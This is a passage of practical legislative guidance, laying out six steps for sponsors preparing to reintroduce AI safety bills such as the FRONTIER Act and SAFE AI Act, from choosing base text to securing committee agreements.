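Sponsors can do most of this work before the new committees organize, which usually takes several weeks. Each step produces a document that anyone judging the work can ask to see.

1. **Choose the base text.** Keep a marked copy showing every change from the last public version and the reason for it. For the FRONTIER Act, this means deciding between the July bill and Trahan's revision before asking anyone to cosponsor.
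2. **Find sponsors in both chambers and both parties.** Introduce identical text in the House and Senate. Send former cosponsors the marked copy and get a new answer from each. A Senate count should name the Republicans needed to reach 60, not just assume that some will appear.
3. **Share definitions with companion bills.** "Frontier model", "loss of control" and "critical safety incident" should mean the same thing in each. Put the full definition in every bill, because a cross-reference to a companion that fails leads nowhere, and update all the copies together.
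4. **State a rule for conflicts.** For each pair of bills that could both pass, specify which emergency order prevails, which agency receives reports and which court hears challenges. Test the rule with the bills passing in either order. If the bill affects state law, list the existing state laws that stay in force.
5. **Recalculate the dates.** Replace deadlines that have passed and remove references to revoked orders. Start the federal duties before, or at the same time as, any limit on state law. Check that an official will be in office to issue the first rules, with money to do it.
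6. **Get committee agreements in writing.** Ask the parliamentarians about the likely referrals before fixing the wording. Each chair with a claim should then agree to a date for acting or to waive the committee's turn, and identify any provisions that must stay in the bill. Beyer said in November that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were already seeking comments in coordination with the relevant committees. The new chairs will need to confirm anything that their predecessors promised.
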